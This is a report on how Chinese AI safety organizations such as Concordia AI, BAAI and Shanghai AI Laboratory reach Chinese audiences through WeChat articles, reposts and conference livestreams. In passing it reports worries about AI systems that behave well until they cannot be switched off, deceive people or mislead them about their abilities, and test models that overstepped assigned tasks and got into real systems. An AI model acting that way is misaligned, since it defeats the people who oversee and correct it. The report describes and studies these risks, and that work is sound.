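# How Chinese AI safety organizations reach Chinese audiences through WeChat, livestreams and video

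## The organizations, the platform and the Chinese vocabulary of AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A fairly small number of research institutes, university groups and independent organizations in China work on it, and some of them also explain it to the Chinese public. They do much of this through articles, conference livestreams and lectures on WeChat, the Tencent app most Chinese people use to send messages and read articles. Some of their readers and viewers are students who could later work in the field.

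*Alignment* (对齐, duiqi) means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of government-linked Chinese institutions, cites a 2021 Chinese paper's example of why this is hard. An AI with the goal of making people smile could achieve it by making them happy or by stimulating their facial muscles.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The 2021 paper also covers this, including the worry that a system might behave well only until people can no longer switch it off. The idea has since spread beyond academic papers. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, raised it in a speech in May 2023, according to *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia AI's English newsletter. He was apparently the first chief executive of a big Chinese technology company to do so in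 public. Two years later, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a risk framework from China's most influential AI standards body.

*Frontier AI safety* is work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) distinguishes such risks, such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, from more immediate problems like privacy violations and biased outputs. *Field-building* is deliberate work to bring people into a research field and keep them there, through courses, events, grants and jobs. Explaining a subject to the public may or may not bring people into the field and keep them there.

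### Four organizations

Concordia AI (安远AI) is the only one of the four that works solely on AI safety and governance. Brian Tse founded it in Beijing after working in AI governance research in Britain and consulting for OpenAI around 2019. Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise and says that no government or political group funds it, but who does fund it remains unclear. In a 2025 interview for *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse described three lines of work: standards and policy, safety frameworks for companies, and international dialogue, which includes running forums at large AI conferences. Tse did not list writing for ordinary Chinese readers. However, Concordia AI's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also mentions supporting "AI safety communities in China", which requires introducing people to the subject. Tse did similar work early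 on. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile on the site of a governance research centre, credits Tse with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and with advising AI authors on publishing in China. The newsletter reached its thirty-first brief in October 2026, according to its archive. Concordia AI publishes separate articles on WeChat for Chinese readers.

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院) is a non-profit research institute that builds large AI models. Ding (2019) reported in *ChinAI #73* that Beijing's science commission and the government of Haidian, the city's technology district, set it up in November 2018 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology, universities and companies. The city and the ministry fund it. BAAI addresses the public largely to recruit. In a notice on Tsinghua University's careers site, it lists "fostering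 top talents" as one of its purposes, and Huang Tiejun, who has led the institute, told a Beijing newspaper that it was the "first stop" for AI talent in the city, according to Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025). Safety is a smaller part of its work, though its leaders care about it. Huang co-wrote the 2021 paper with the smiling example, and both he and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman at the time of the 2024 survey, have spoken about extreme risks. The institute's annual June meeting, the BAAI Conference, has included a separate forum on safety.

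Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) is the state-backed counterpart in Shanghai. The city's acting mayor unveiled it in July 2020 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly government-backed event, according to China Services Info's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (2020). The municipal government funds it, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* leaves open whether the national government does too. In 2025 the laboratory and the city's science commission jointly called for research proposals on basic AI theory, with 500,000 yuan for each project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025).

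Zhou Bowen became its director in mid-2024. MERICS's *Profile* reports that in a first speech in the job, at WAIC 2024, Zhou called for moving AI investment towards safety and compared artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to nuclear fusion. According to Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service, Zhou calls the underlying idea the "AI-45° Law". It holds that safety and capability should advance at roughly the same pace, close to the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. In Zhou's view, safety has lagged well behind because companies around the world invest far more in performance. Changing that requires the attention of officials and funders as well as researchers.

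Yang Yaodong leads Peking University's alignment group, known in English as the PAIR Lab. Much of its early work modified reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The group's "safe" version trains the model to be as helpful as it can while staying under a separate limit on harm. Concordia AI reported in 2023 that the resulting model, Beaver, did better on safety measures than Alpaca, a Stanford model with the same base, but that the promise of the approach was still unclear. The group also released OmniSafe, a free software toolkit with guides for beginners, and invites visitors to its code page, PKU Alignment, to follow its AI safety project. This outreach can help a professor recruit students. Peking University is a state university, but it is not publicly clear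 which grants or companies support the group.

The four have close ties. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University among the founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. That network, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Concordia AI co-hosted the safety forum at the 2023 BAAI Conference and wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four organizations' audiences very likely overlap, so adding up their read counts would count many people twice.

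### How a WeChat public account works

WeChat is an obvious choice of platform because it is so widely used. NATO StratCom COE's *A look into WeChat* reproduces a late 2020 survey in which 73.2% of Chinese internet users aged 16 to 64 had used Weixin, the mainland version of the app, in the previous month.

A public account (公众号), also called an official account, is a publishing account inside WeChat. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* compares the system to the newsletter service Substack and notes that anyone can open an account. Ministries, newspapers, companies and private individuals all open them, subject to the platform's registration rules.

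The type of account determines how often its owner can send articles to followers. A subscription account (订阅号), meant for publishers, can send one batch of articles a day, and a service account (服务号), meant for businesses dealing with customers, can send four batches a month, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to WeChat Official Accounts*. Webcertain, a marketing agency, puts the maximum at eight articles a batch, while ChoZan's *Which WeChat Official Account Suits You Best?* gives six for subscription accounts. The exact numbers are uncertain, because these are all guides for advertisers and Tencent revises its rules. Messages from a service account appear among a user's personal chats and trigger an alert, while articles from a subscription account go into a separate folder without one. An organization that wants to publish every few days therefore needs a subscription account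 and has to rely on followers opening that folder unprompted.

From there an article travels roughly like this:

1. The account owner writes it in WeChat's editor and decides whether to push it to followers or only to publish it. The Egg's *WeChat Official Account Update* explains the difference: pushes are capped, but an owner can also publish an article and place it in the account's menu or in an automatic reply.
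2. A pushed article appears in each follower's subscription folder, in a feed that ChinaTalk's writer describes as mostly chronological.
3. A reader forwards it to a friend or a group chat, or posts it to Moments (朋友圈), a feed that only the reader's own contacts see.
4. WeChat recommends it to other people, partly because their contacts have marked it as worth reading and partly through its own ranking software. These people need not follow the account.

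The third step may matter most for a specialist subject. When a doctoral student shares a link in a laboratory's group chat, it reaches the people a safety organization hopes to find. But group chats are private, so outsiders cannot trace how the link spreads.

Outsiders can see the read counter at the foot of an article, which shows how many times people have opened it, up to 100,000. Above that, WeChat displays only "100,000+" (10万+), so an article with 110,000 reads looks the same as one with three million. Even below that ceiling, the count does not show how many different people read the article, how far they got or what they do for a living. The account owner has better statistics, including the number of followers, which WeChat does not show to the public. The counter appears only inside the app, so people who open the article in an ordinary web browser do not see it.

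WeChat Channels (视频号) is the app's section for short videos and livestreams. An organization can link its Channels account to its public account, so that each can direct its audience to the other. An article announcing a conference can include a card that readers tap to get an alert when the stream begins. Viewers can share the stream in their chats while it runs. Afterwards, the organizers can post clips on Channels and publish a written account of the talks as a new article. Like the read counter, the view count for a stream may count the same person twice, for example if they leave at lunch and return in the afternoon.

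### What search engines can find

Most of this material is hard to reach from the open web. In October 2021 Bloomberg reported that Google and Microsoft's Bing had begun showing WeChat articles, which people could previously find only through the app's own search or through Sogou, a smaller search engine that Tencent controls. Bloomberg interpreted this as a response to government pressure for a more open internet. Tencent told Iris Deng of the *South China Morning Post* that it was a mistake, because an upgrade had left a loophole in the file that tells search engines which pages to skip, and that it had closed the loophole. Silicon UK found that some articles still appeared on Google and Bing afterwards. Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, had no access. Those reports are five years old, and it is uncertain how much outside search engines index today.

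When a Sogou search returns nothing, it can mean that nobody wrote about the subject or that Sogou suppressed the results. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) examined eight search platforms available in China, including Sogou, and found more than 60,000 rules that remove some or all of the results for particular searches.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* worked around this by running the same Mandarin searches on Google and Sogou, trying several words for "testing" and "evaluation", and then searching for each organization by name. It cites WeChat articles from BAAI and Concordia AI and gives an archived copy of each. Even this careful search finds mainly what a searcher already knows to look for. Nobody outside Tencent can compile a complete list of Chinese articles on AI safety with their read counts. The available figures are often ones that an organization chose to announce, and organizations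 tend to announce high numbers. An article with no known read count may have had very few readers or tens of thousands.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which would make it a difficult search term even with a perfect search engine. An English translator's choice between the two can also change what a sentence is about.

Communist Party documents use the phrase 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, which can be translated as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". Translated this way, it sounds like an instruction to engineers to build systems that do not malfunction or escape their operators' control. But 安全 can also mean "secure", which makes the phrase sound like a call for national strength through technology that foreign governments cannot cut off or tamper with. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie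 Endowment, who argues that the Party has historically meant mainly the second.

Specialists still disagree over particular cases. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* ("AI safety and security" in the English version). Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, thought it showed a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), thinks this is far too hopeful. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories had contributed to official standards that use the same word and put breaches of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks. Colville is right that political control is part of what these companies mean by the word, but the standards do not show that they mean nothing else, and Colville grants that some of the 31 risks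 match international standards.

At the time of the 2024 survey, the "Safety and values" category on FlagEval, BAAI's own testing platform, covered both senses. It tested whether a model would produce material useful for cyberattacks and whether it would slander the Communist Party, but not whether it could escape human control.

Translators render *anquan* in different ways. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper uses "security" even in a passage that starts from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where most English readers would expect "safety". Ding prints both words in *ChinAI #343*, separated by a slash. Chinese organizers can remove some of the doubt by adding a second term, as Concordia AI and BAAI did when they called their 2023 forum "AI安全与对齐" (AI safety and alignment). Without such a hint, an article headed 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") might be about leaked personal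 data, forbidden chatbot answers or loss of control, and readers have to open it to find out. Any count of articles, courses or readers under that heading therefore includes much more than frontier AI safety.

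## How AI safety articles reach readers on WeChat

Chinese readers probably come across AI safety on WeChat without looking for it. AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two technology accounts with millions of followers each, publish summaries of Western essays about dangerous AI alongside news of the latest models. Concordia AI, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also use WeChat, but anything they write about safety presumably has far fewer readers.

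### What the safety organizations publish

Concordia AI's Chinese account is the WeChat account most devoted to AI safety. Searches of the open web turned up no list of what it has published and no follower or read counts.

Concordia AI's English announcements at least show what news it has had to share. In 2026 it released a quarterly report on AI risks on 29 May and the new edition of its survey *State of AI Safety in China*, with an interactive website, on 14 July. On 17 July it invited readers to its safety forum at WAIC in Shanghai, and on 11 August it summarized what the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Shanghai AI Laboratory's director Zhou Bowen and other speakers had said there. The Cognitive Revolution also lists a hiring announcement from autumn 2025 among Concordia AI's publications.

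The Chinese account probably covered the Shanghai forum, but the English newsletter's dates do not show when Chinese readers heard of it, or in what form. Concordia AI says the English newsletter has "over 1,000 subscribers", but this does not show how large the Chinese audience is.

A safety account can also translate foreign papers, but other institutions do this too. On 20 May 2024 the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a warning by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other prominent researchers. A week later a Tsinghua school posted a Chinese translation of the full paper, in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The school had its own reason to post it, as is clear from the headline, because its professor Xue Lan co-wrote the paper.

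BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory build large models, so their accounts cover safety alongside a lot of other news. The Shanghai laboratory's main contribution to AI safety is probably the risk management framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A later technical report, to which Concordia AI staff contributed, tested more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. The laboratory and Concordia AI both have reason to announce work like this. Searches found no follower or read figures for the BAAI and Shanghai laboratory accounts, as was the case for Concordia AI.

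Even a follower count could overstate interest in an account's articles, because some people presumably follow only to get a free item. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America visited WAIC in July 2026, when the temperature in Shanghai was above 100°F. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Sacks describes company booths that handed out cold water to visitors who scanned a code to follow them on WeChat.

### From release to repost

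Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is a good test of how far an outsider can trace an item's path to readers. The website compares models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and the most worrying models score high on capability and low on safety.

The English launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, summarizes the first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen in every area, by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason before answering were much more capable than others but about equally safe. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty. Concordia AI treats dishonesty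 as an early warning for loss of control because a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or intentions.

Some findings concern products that Chinese readers use. The risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had risen and then fallen in three of the four areas, while the biological risk from Hunyuan models had risen steeply. Tencent makes Hunyuan and owns WeChat, so a WeChat article on the report would contain criticism of the platform's owner.

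Concordia AI posted these findings on LessWrong, an English-language forum popular with AI safety researchers. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026, and its English newsletter covered the launch more than three weeks later, on 12 August. A Chinese article on WeChat was the obvious next step, because readers could forward it and other sites could repost it. Searches outside the app found no such article or repost, so if one exists, its readership is unknown.

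Articles from the big accounts are easier to trace as they spread. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American and a Chinese company race to build AI far more capable than people, came out in English in early April 2025. Within a day, AI Era published an article about it on WeChat, under a headline about the arrival of the "doomsday timeline". The same article then appeared on the financial site Sina Finance and on The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet. AI Era's headline gave the scenario's length as 76 pages instead of 71. A small blog repeated the error two days later, so its owner had probably copied from AI Era or from someone who had.

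State media articles, which now also cover frontier AI safety, spread in much the same way. Xinhua published *AI越界警示* (2026), a warning about AI systems that overstep their limits, on its website at 10:07 on 28 October. Legal Daily posted the same article, also titled *AI越界警示* (2026), 57 minutes later. Its author, Hu Naying, works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Hu describes models that went beyond their assigned tasks during tests and got into real systems.

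By early December, 前沿装备志 (2026), a contributor to Sina Finance, had reused the material in *前沿AI赛道这么火热，背后的风险会不会比收益还大啊？* (roughly, "With frontier AI so hot, could the risks outweigh the benefits?"), which was written partly by AI, according to a notice at the end. The article keeps Hu's point that such behaviour does not prove that AI is conscious, but omits Hu's warning that the results do not translate directly into everyday risk because some of the tests had switched off the safeguards used in public products. Readers could easily come away more alarmed than Hu intended.

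Reposting also makes readership harder to measure, because the read counter on the original WeChat article misses everyone who read it on another site.

### AI Era, Synced and the Western essays

AI Era and Synced both started in 2015. ChinaTalk says AI Era mixes repackaged stories from Western technology media, accessible explanations of new research and material for enthusiasts, and does little original reporting. Synced follows machine learning research more closely and has its own directory of models. None of the articles that ChinaTalk suggests as starting points is about safety. They include AI Era's test of an OpenAI coding model and Synced's report on a new research agent from Alibaba.

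Still, both accounts cover safety when a well-known Westerner writes about it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. AI Era summarized it the next day and compared the technology to a sword of Damocles. It also called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he is a prominent supporter of American controls on chip exports to China and the essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. AI Era seems to have covered the essay without being asked, probably because a dramatic essay by a famous chief executive is easy to summarize and likely to attract readers.

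Both examples come from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Calvin Duff's study of how Chinese media covered Western safety writing. It is the best evidence available on the subject. During a fellowship at GovAI, Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years. The sources include WeChat articles, financial news sites and discussions on Zhihu (知乎), a large question-and-answer website.

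| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Duff's estimate of total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its lead through a state project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
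| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A race between the United States and China could lead to superintelligence | Over 20 | Likely over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | Powerful AI brings several major risks, each of which needs its own defences | Over 20 | Likely over 1 million |

Duff thinks the higher numbers for the two later essays are a sign of growing Chinese interest in very advanced AI, perhaps partly because of the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. That may be right, but four essays are little evidence of a trend, and they differ in other ways besides their dates. "Superintelligence Strategy" is mostly about deterrence between states, which Duff considers more sensitive in China and less interesting to technology readers. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out, because Aschenbrenner's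 hedge fund was doing well. Those later readers may have been more interested in the fund's returns than in the essay's argument.

The readership totals are rough. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than 100,000. Those six account for at least 600,000 views across all four essays. The rest of the total depends on the exact counts for the other sources, which the article does not list, and on how far the top six went above 100,000, which WeChat does not show for its own articles. Zhihu does show higher counts, with nearly 200,000 views for discussions of "AI 2027" and nearly 280,000 for discussions of Amodei's essay. People who read one article about "AI 2027" may well have read three, so "over 1 million" views could easily mean several hundred thousand people.

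That would still be a large audience for essays about losing control of AI. Duff also found that the biggest technology and finance sites, including Sina Finance and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), covered all four essays. State-affiliated bodies covered them much less. The Paper published pieces on two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

According to Duff, 85% of the sources, or about 52 of the 61, were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's argument. Duff calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", but the figure is better evidence for "serious" than for "sympathetic", because a writer who summarizes an essay overnight has little time to form a view of it and a translator has no reason to give one. The figure does show that few Chinese writers dismissed the essays or attacked them as American propaganda, which they might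 well have done given the essays' content about China. Some readers clearly took the danger seriously. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

The sample has gaps that more articles would not fill. In the body of the article, Duff does not give the search terms, name the sites searched or explain what counted as a neutral source, so the count would be hard for others to repeat. A search also tends to find coverage that did well, but one fairly faithful summary of "AI 2027" on a Chinese site for software developers had only 24 views about two weeks after it appeared. The four essays in the study were among the most talked-about of their kind in English, and an ordinary alignment paper might get no Chinese coverage. The study also leaves out articles written by Chinese safety organizations, so it cannot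 show whether those do better or worse than coverage of the English essays.

The articles' effect on readers is even less certain. Duff suggests that contributors to AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and important employees at Chinese AI companies, and cites Matt Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign ideas into regulation. This is plausible, but Duff did not interview any officials or engineers. The study cannot show whether hundreds of readers or almost none changed their minds, looked for a course or applied for a job in safety research.

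### What the Chinese versions left out

US-China competition is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it, almost always in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. If each source covered only one essay, about ten of the 19 articles on the other two essays mentioned it too. Coverage of Amodei's essay, one of the two most widely covered, therefore lowered the overall figure considerably.

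The articles removed or softened references to China to varying degrees. An account called 硅星GenAI kept Amodei's concern about people misusing AI to seize power but dropped his specific focus on the Chinese government. A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wall Street News published an almost complete translation but left out the paragraph that singles out the CCP as a threat. AI Era's article on "AI 2027" included a timeline but omitted all the events involving China.

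Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these choices without instructions from the state, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some sources did discuss the passages about China. The technology site 36Kr made similar changes when it translated an article by Zilan Qian comparing American AI girlfriends with Chinese AI boyfriends. Qian reported in ChinaTalk that the translation omitted the whole section on why the Chinese government regulates such products, which linked the rules to the falling birth rate, and changed "inside the Great Firewall" to "inside the Great Wall". Qian attributed the cuts partly to politics and partly to length, and both may also explain the cuts to the safety essays.

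Cutting the paragraph on the Party leaves most of Amodei's argument about AI systems that escape human control intact. "AI 2027" loses more when China is removed, because the race between the US and China is the reason the companies in the scenario continue after they see signs that their systems are misaligned. Without it, readers learn that AI takes over but not why nobody stopped it, and a scenario meant to warn about bad decisions starts to make the outcome look inevitable.

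### What a safety account can add

Duff concludes that Western authors can inform Chinese audiences "even without deliberate outreach". If so, Chinese safety organizations might reasonably wonder why they should write articles at all. Concordia AI is unlikely to reach as many readers as AI Era, and it can't easily restore the missing passages about the Party because its account faces the same pressures.

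CAICT and the research institutes at Alibaba and Tencent also publish policy analysis on WeChat, and ChinaTalk's guide recommends their accounts to readers who want more depth. The guide does not mention Concordia AI, BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is weak evidence that they are little known, because the guide collects personal recommendations for English-speaking readers who want general AI news. But it suggests that people can follow Chinese AI closely on WeChat without coming across a safety organization.

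The best reason for a specialist account is probably that it can publish things nobody else would write. AI Era depends heavily on material from Western authors and laboratories, and Western authors rarely write for a Chinese student who wants to know how Qwen compares with DeepSeek on biological risk. Concordia AI addresses such questions on its monitoring platform, which it updates whether or not safety is in the news. A large account can then report the results to a far bigger audience, though it is not known whether any has done so.

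Specialist organizations are also more likely to keep the caveats, because their reputations depend on careful testing. Whoever wrote the December piece on Sina Finance had no particular reason to keep Hu's point about disabled safeguards. But articles that keep the caveats will probably get fewer clicks than ones about doomsday.

Some readers finish an article and want to act on it. A summary in AI Era may persuade a computer science student that loss of control is a serious problem, but the next article in the feed is likely to be about a new coding model. Concordia AI can follow its article with a forum invitation or a job advertisement. For an organization that wants researchers, fifty such students may be worth more than 100,000 casual readers. To find out whether its articles reach them, Concordia AI could ask job applicants and forum guests which article first interested them in AI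 safety and which account they read it on.

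## Conference forums and what their livestream figures mean

Safety organizations can also use big AI conferences to reach people who came for something else. Talks on loss of control appear on the same programme as model launches and robot demonstrations, so someone who tunes in for a famous chief executive may stay for the next speaker. Concordia AI has taken this approach with forums at the BAAI Conference in Beijing and WAIC in Shanghai.

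### The 2023 forum in Beijing

Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the most famous of these forums, a full-day event on AI safety and alignment at the BAAI Conference on 10 June 2023. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley and the leading Beijing universities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened the forum by video link, just over six months after ChatGPT's release. The hall was packed and the applause loud, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023).

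Altman argued that very capable AI could create enormous wealth but that countries would have to manage its risks together. He wanted international standards that many countries help write, and ways to check that others are developing powerful systems safely. He said researchers could start by sharing what they learn about safety. He also described scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Concordia AI emphasized his call for Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment and noted that Western media reported the speech widely.

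Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, spoke with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They discussed how AI decisions could reflect everyone's interests, and how countries could agree to cooperate before an arms race began. Yao was a good choice for a Chinese audience because he has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Tsinghua's elite "Yao class" is named after him.

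Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's dean, said it would be hard to control something more intelligent than people. He thought researchers knew too little about building safe AI for anyone to declare the discussion closed.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, gave the last talk, much of it technical. He had been studying "mortal computation", in which a network learns to use the quirks of one piece of hardware. This could save a great deal of energy, but what the network has learned is lost when that hardware dies, whereas people can copy an ordinary digital model to any number of machines. He had come to think superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to expect. He worried most that such systems would become very good at deceiving people and could then get them to do almost anything. He saw one "fairly small advantage" in the fact that people build these systems, which may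 therefore lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave our ancestors.

Hinton also told the audience that he was old and hoped "young and brilliant researchers like you" would find a way to keep superintelligence from taking control. This may have been the day's most useful remark for an organization that wants more safety researchers.

People who followed the rest of the conference also heard the opposite view from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that future systems would be controllable because people would set their goals. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave a more practical talk about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He pointed out that AI researchers can examine every neuron in a network, while brain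 scientists can measure only some of a brain's neurons at a time. The field was still small, and he thought more researchers could make real progress.

Most information about the stream comes from LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a machine-translated notice from the day before. It lists Altman's session at 9 a.m. and Hinton's at 4:40 p.m. A news outlet, "Huasheng News" in the translation, planned to carry the forum on its own app, on the social network Weibo and on WeChat Channels. The notice also lists a talk by Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the launch of a Chinese book on "man-machine alignment", apparently a translation of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. These were plans, and some of the programme may have changed on the day.

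No viewing figure for the forum is public, and it is unclear whether a complete Chinese recording is still online. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) gives a figure of "more than 200 AI scholars and practitioners" for the whole event, some of them online. That must mean the speakers and invited guests, since one full auditorium could easily hold more.

### Safety at later BAAI Conferences

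The later conferences left much less of a public record on safety. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption* (Jiang, 2024) covered the opening day in June 2024 mainly as a launch of models and tools. At the June 2025 opening, the mayor of Beijing, Yin Yong, spoke about AI as a driver of industrial change, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). That report credits a WeChat account of the newspaper Beijing Daily as a source. It is hard to establish from outside WeChat who spoke about safety in those two years, let alone how many people watched.

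One safety talk from 2024 survives because Huang Tiejun returned to it two years later. He had sorted the development of artificial general intelligence into levels, each with its own risk. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), a report on the close of the 2026 conference, lists them:

| Level | What AI can do | Risk or consequence in Huang's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinks less well than people | People misuse it; this stage is over |
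| 1 | Thinks better than people | People must choose between giving up ("lying flat") and "rational trust"; this is happening now |
| 2 | Outperforms people physically too, around 2035 | People can no longer control it physically |
| 3 | Becomes conscious | "The rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Becomes self-aware | People may become an inferior species |
| 5 | Leaves human knowledge and brain design behind | AI may explore the universe alone |

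Many safety researchers would object to the top half of this scheme because a system does not have to be conscious to escape control. People already lose physical control of machines at Huang's second level, where he makes no mention of consciousness. Still, Huang, who chairs a state-funded institute, told a general AI audience that humanity might become an inferior species. He said this at the end of a closing lecture in the forum on AI and neuroscience, most of which was about brains, worms and a simulated heart. Someone who looked only for sessions with "safety" in the title would have missed it.

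The 2026 conference ran on 12 and 13 June. At the opening ceremony, Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, gave a keynote on security and trust when AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are in wide use. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, spoke about intelligence that develops through interaction with the world. These descriptions come from BAAI's press release on the financial site Barchart (2026). HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) summarizes the two keynotes as "AI safety and reinforcement learning". The difference probably again comes from the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Given Diffie's work in cryptography, "security" is likely the better word for his talk, although an agent that outsiders can hijack is also a safety problem. Barto's talk counts as a safety talk only if it dealt with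 the risks of reinforcement learning, and the short description does not mention any.

BAAI listed AI safety among the conference's topics, but the growth was in forums on other subjects. The number of forums on agents rose from one to three, and three more covered world models and robots. A panel on large models discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Safety researchers often treat this as one of the most dangerous developments possible, but the panellists agreed that it might catalyse further progress. In a live podcast, Huang and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, discussed the risks of releasing large numbers of agents into the real world. Safety therefore came up in 2026 mostly in discussions of other subjects, where it reached people who would not have chosen a safety forum.

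### Concordia AI's forums in Shanghai

Concordia AI began holding its own forum at WAIC in 2024. The first, on 5 July, had about 25 speakers, and a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened it (Concordia AI, 2024). The sessions covered safety research, testing, how different countries govern AI, and international cooperation.

Speakers in the research session were the most pessimistic. Yoshua Bengio presented the interim findings of an international scientific report and stressed the shortcomings of current methods. In the panel afterwards, researchers from Berkeley, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure model safety. Yang Yaodong, of Peking University, was especially worried about systems that copy and improve themselves.

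Among the speakers, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, proposed spending 10% of AI research and development funds on safety, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported spending a third. Zhou Bowen set out his 45-degree line in the closing speech. Others disagreed about how to regulate AI. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, saw limits in risk-based rules and described China's approach as based on values instead, while Matt Sheehan thought Chinese and American experts should compare good practice before their leaders sought an agreement.

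Concordia AI put the speeches, including Yang Yaodong's in Shanghai, on YouTube as a playlist. This helps foreign researchers, but the Chinese authorities block YouTube, so viewers in mainland China would need special software to watch. Concordia AI may well have posted Chinese recordings inside WeChat too. In 2025 it posted a short Chinese summary of that year's forum on its WeChat account and promised English readers a longer one with full recordings, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). No audience figures have been published for either year.

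The 2025 conference also had a much more official safety event, a three-hour plenary run by the China AI Safety and Development Association on the opening day. It was the first WAIC plenary devoted to safety, and Hinton, Bengio and Yao all took part. Huo Fupeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, said the association's founders had set it up with government support. No official had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAICT helps to write Chinese standards and test Chinese models, so this warning probably mattered more to companies than anything a foreign guest said.

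CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, streamed a public forum by the association, almost certainly this plenary. CGTN's *Live* (2025) gives the theme as "AI Development and Security", while Concordia AI uses "Safety" in its translation of the session's title. CGTN doesn't report how many people watched. A viewer count would be weak evidence of reach among Chinese students anyway, because CGTN's English stream is mainly for people abroad. Concordia AI also links to a full recording of the plenary.

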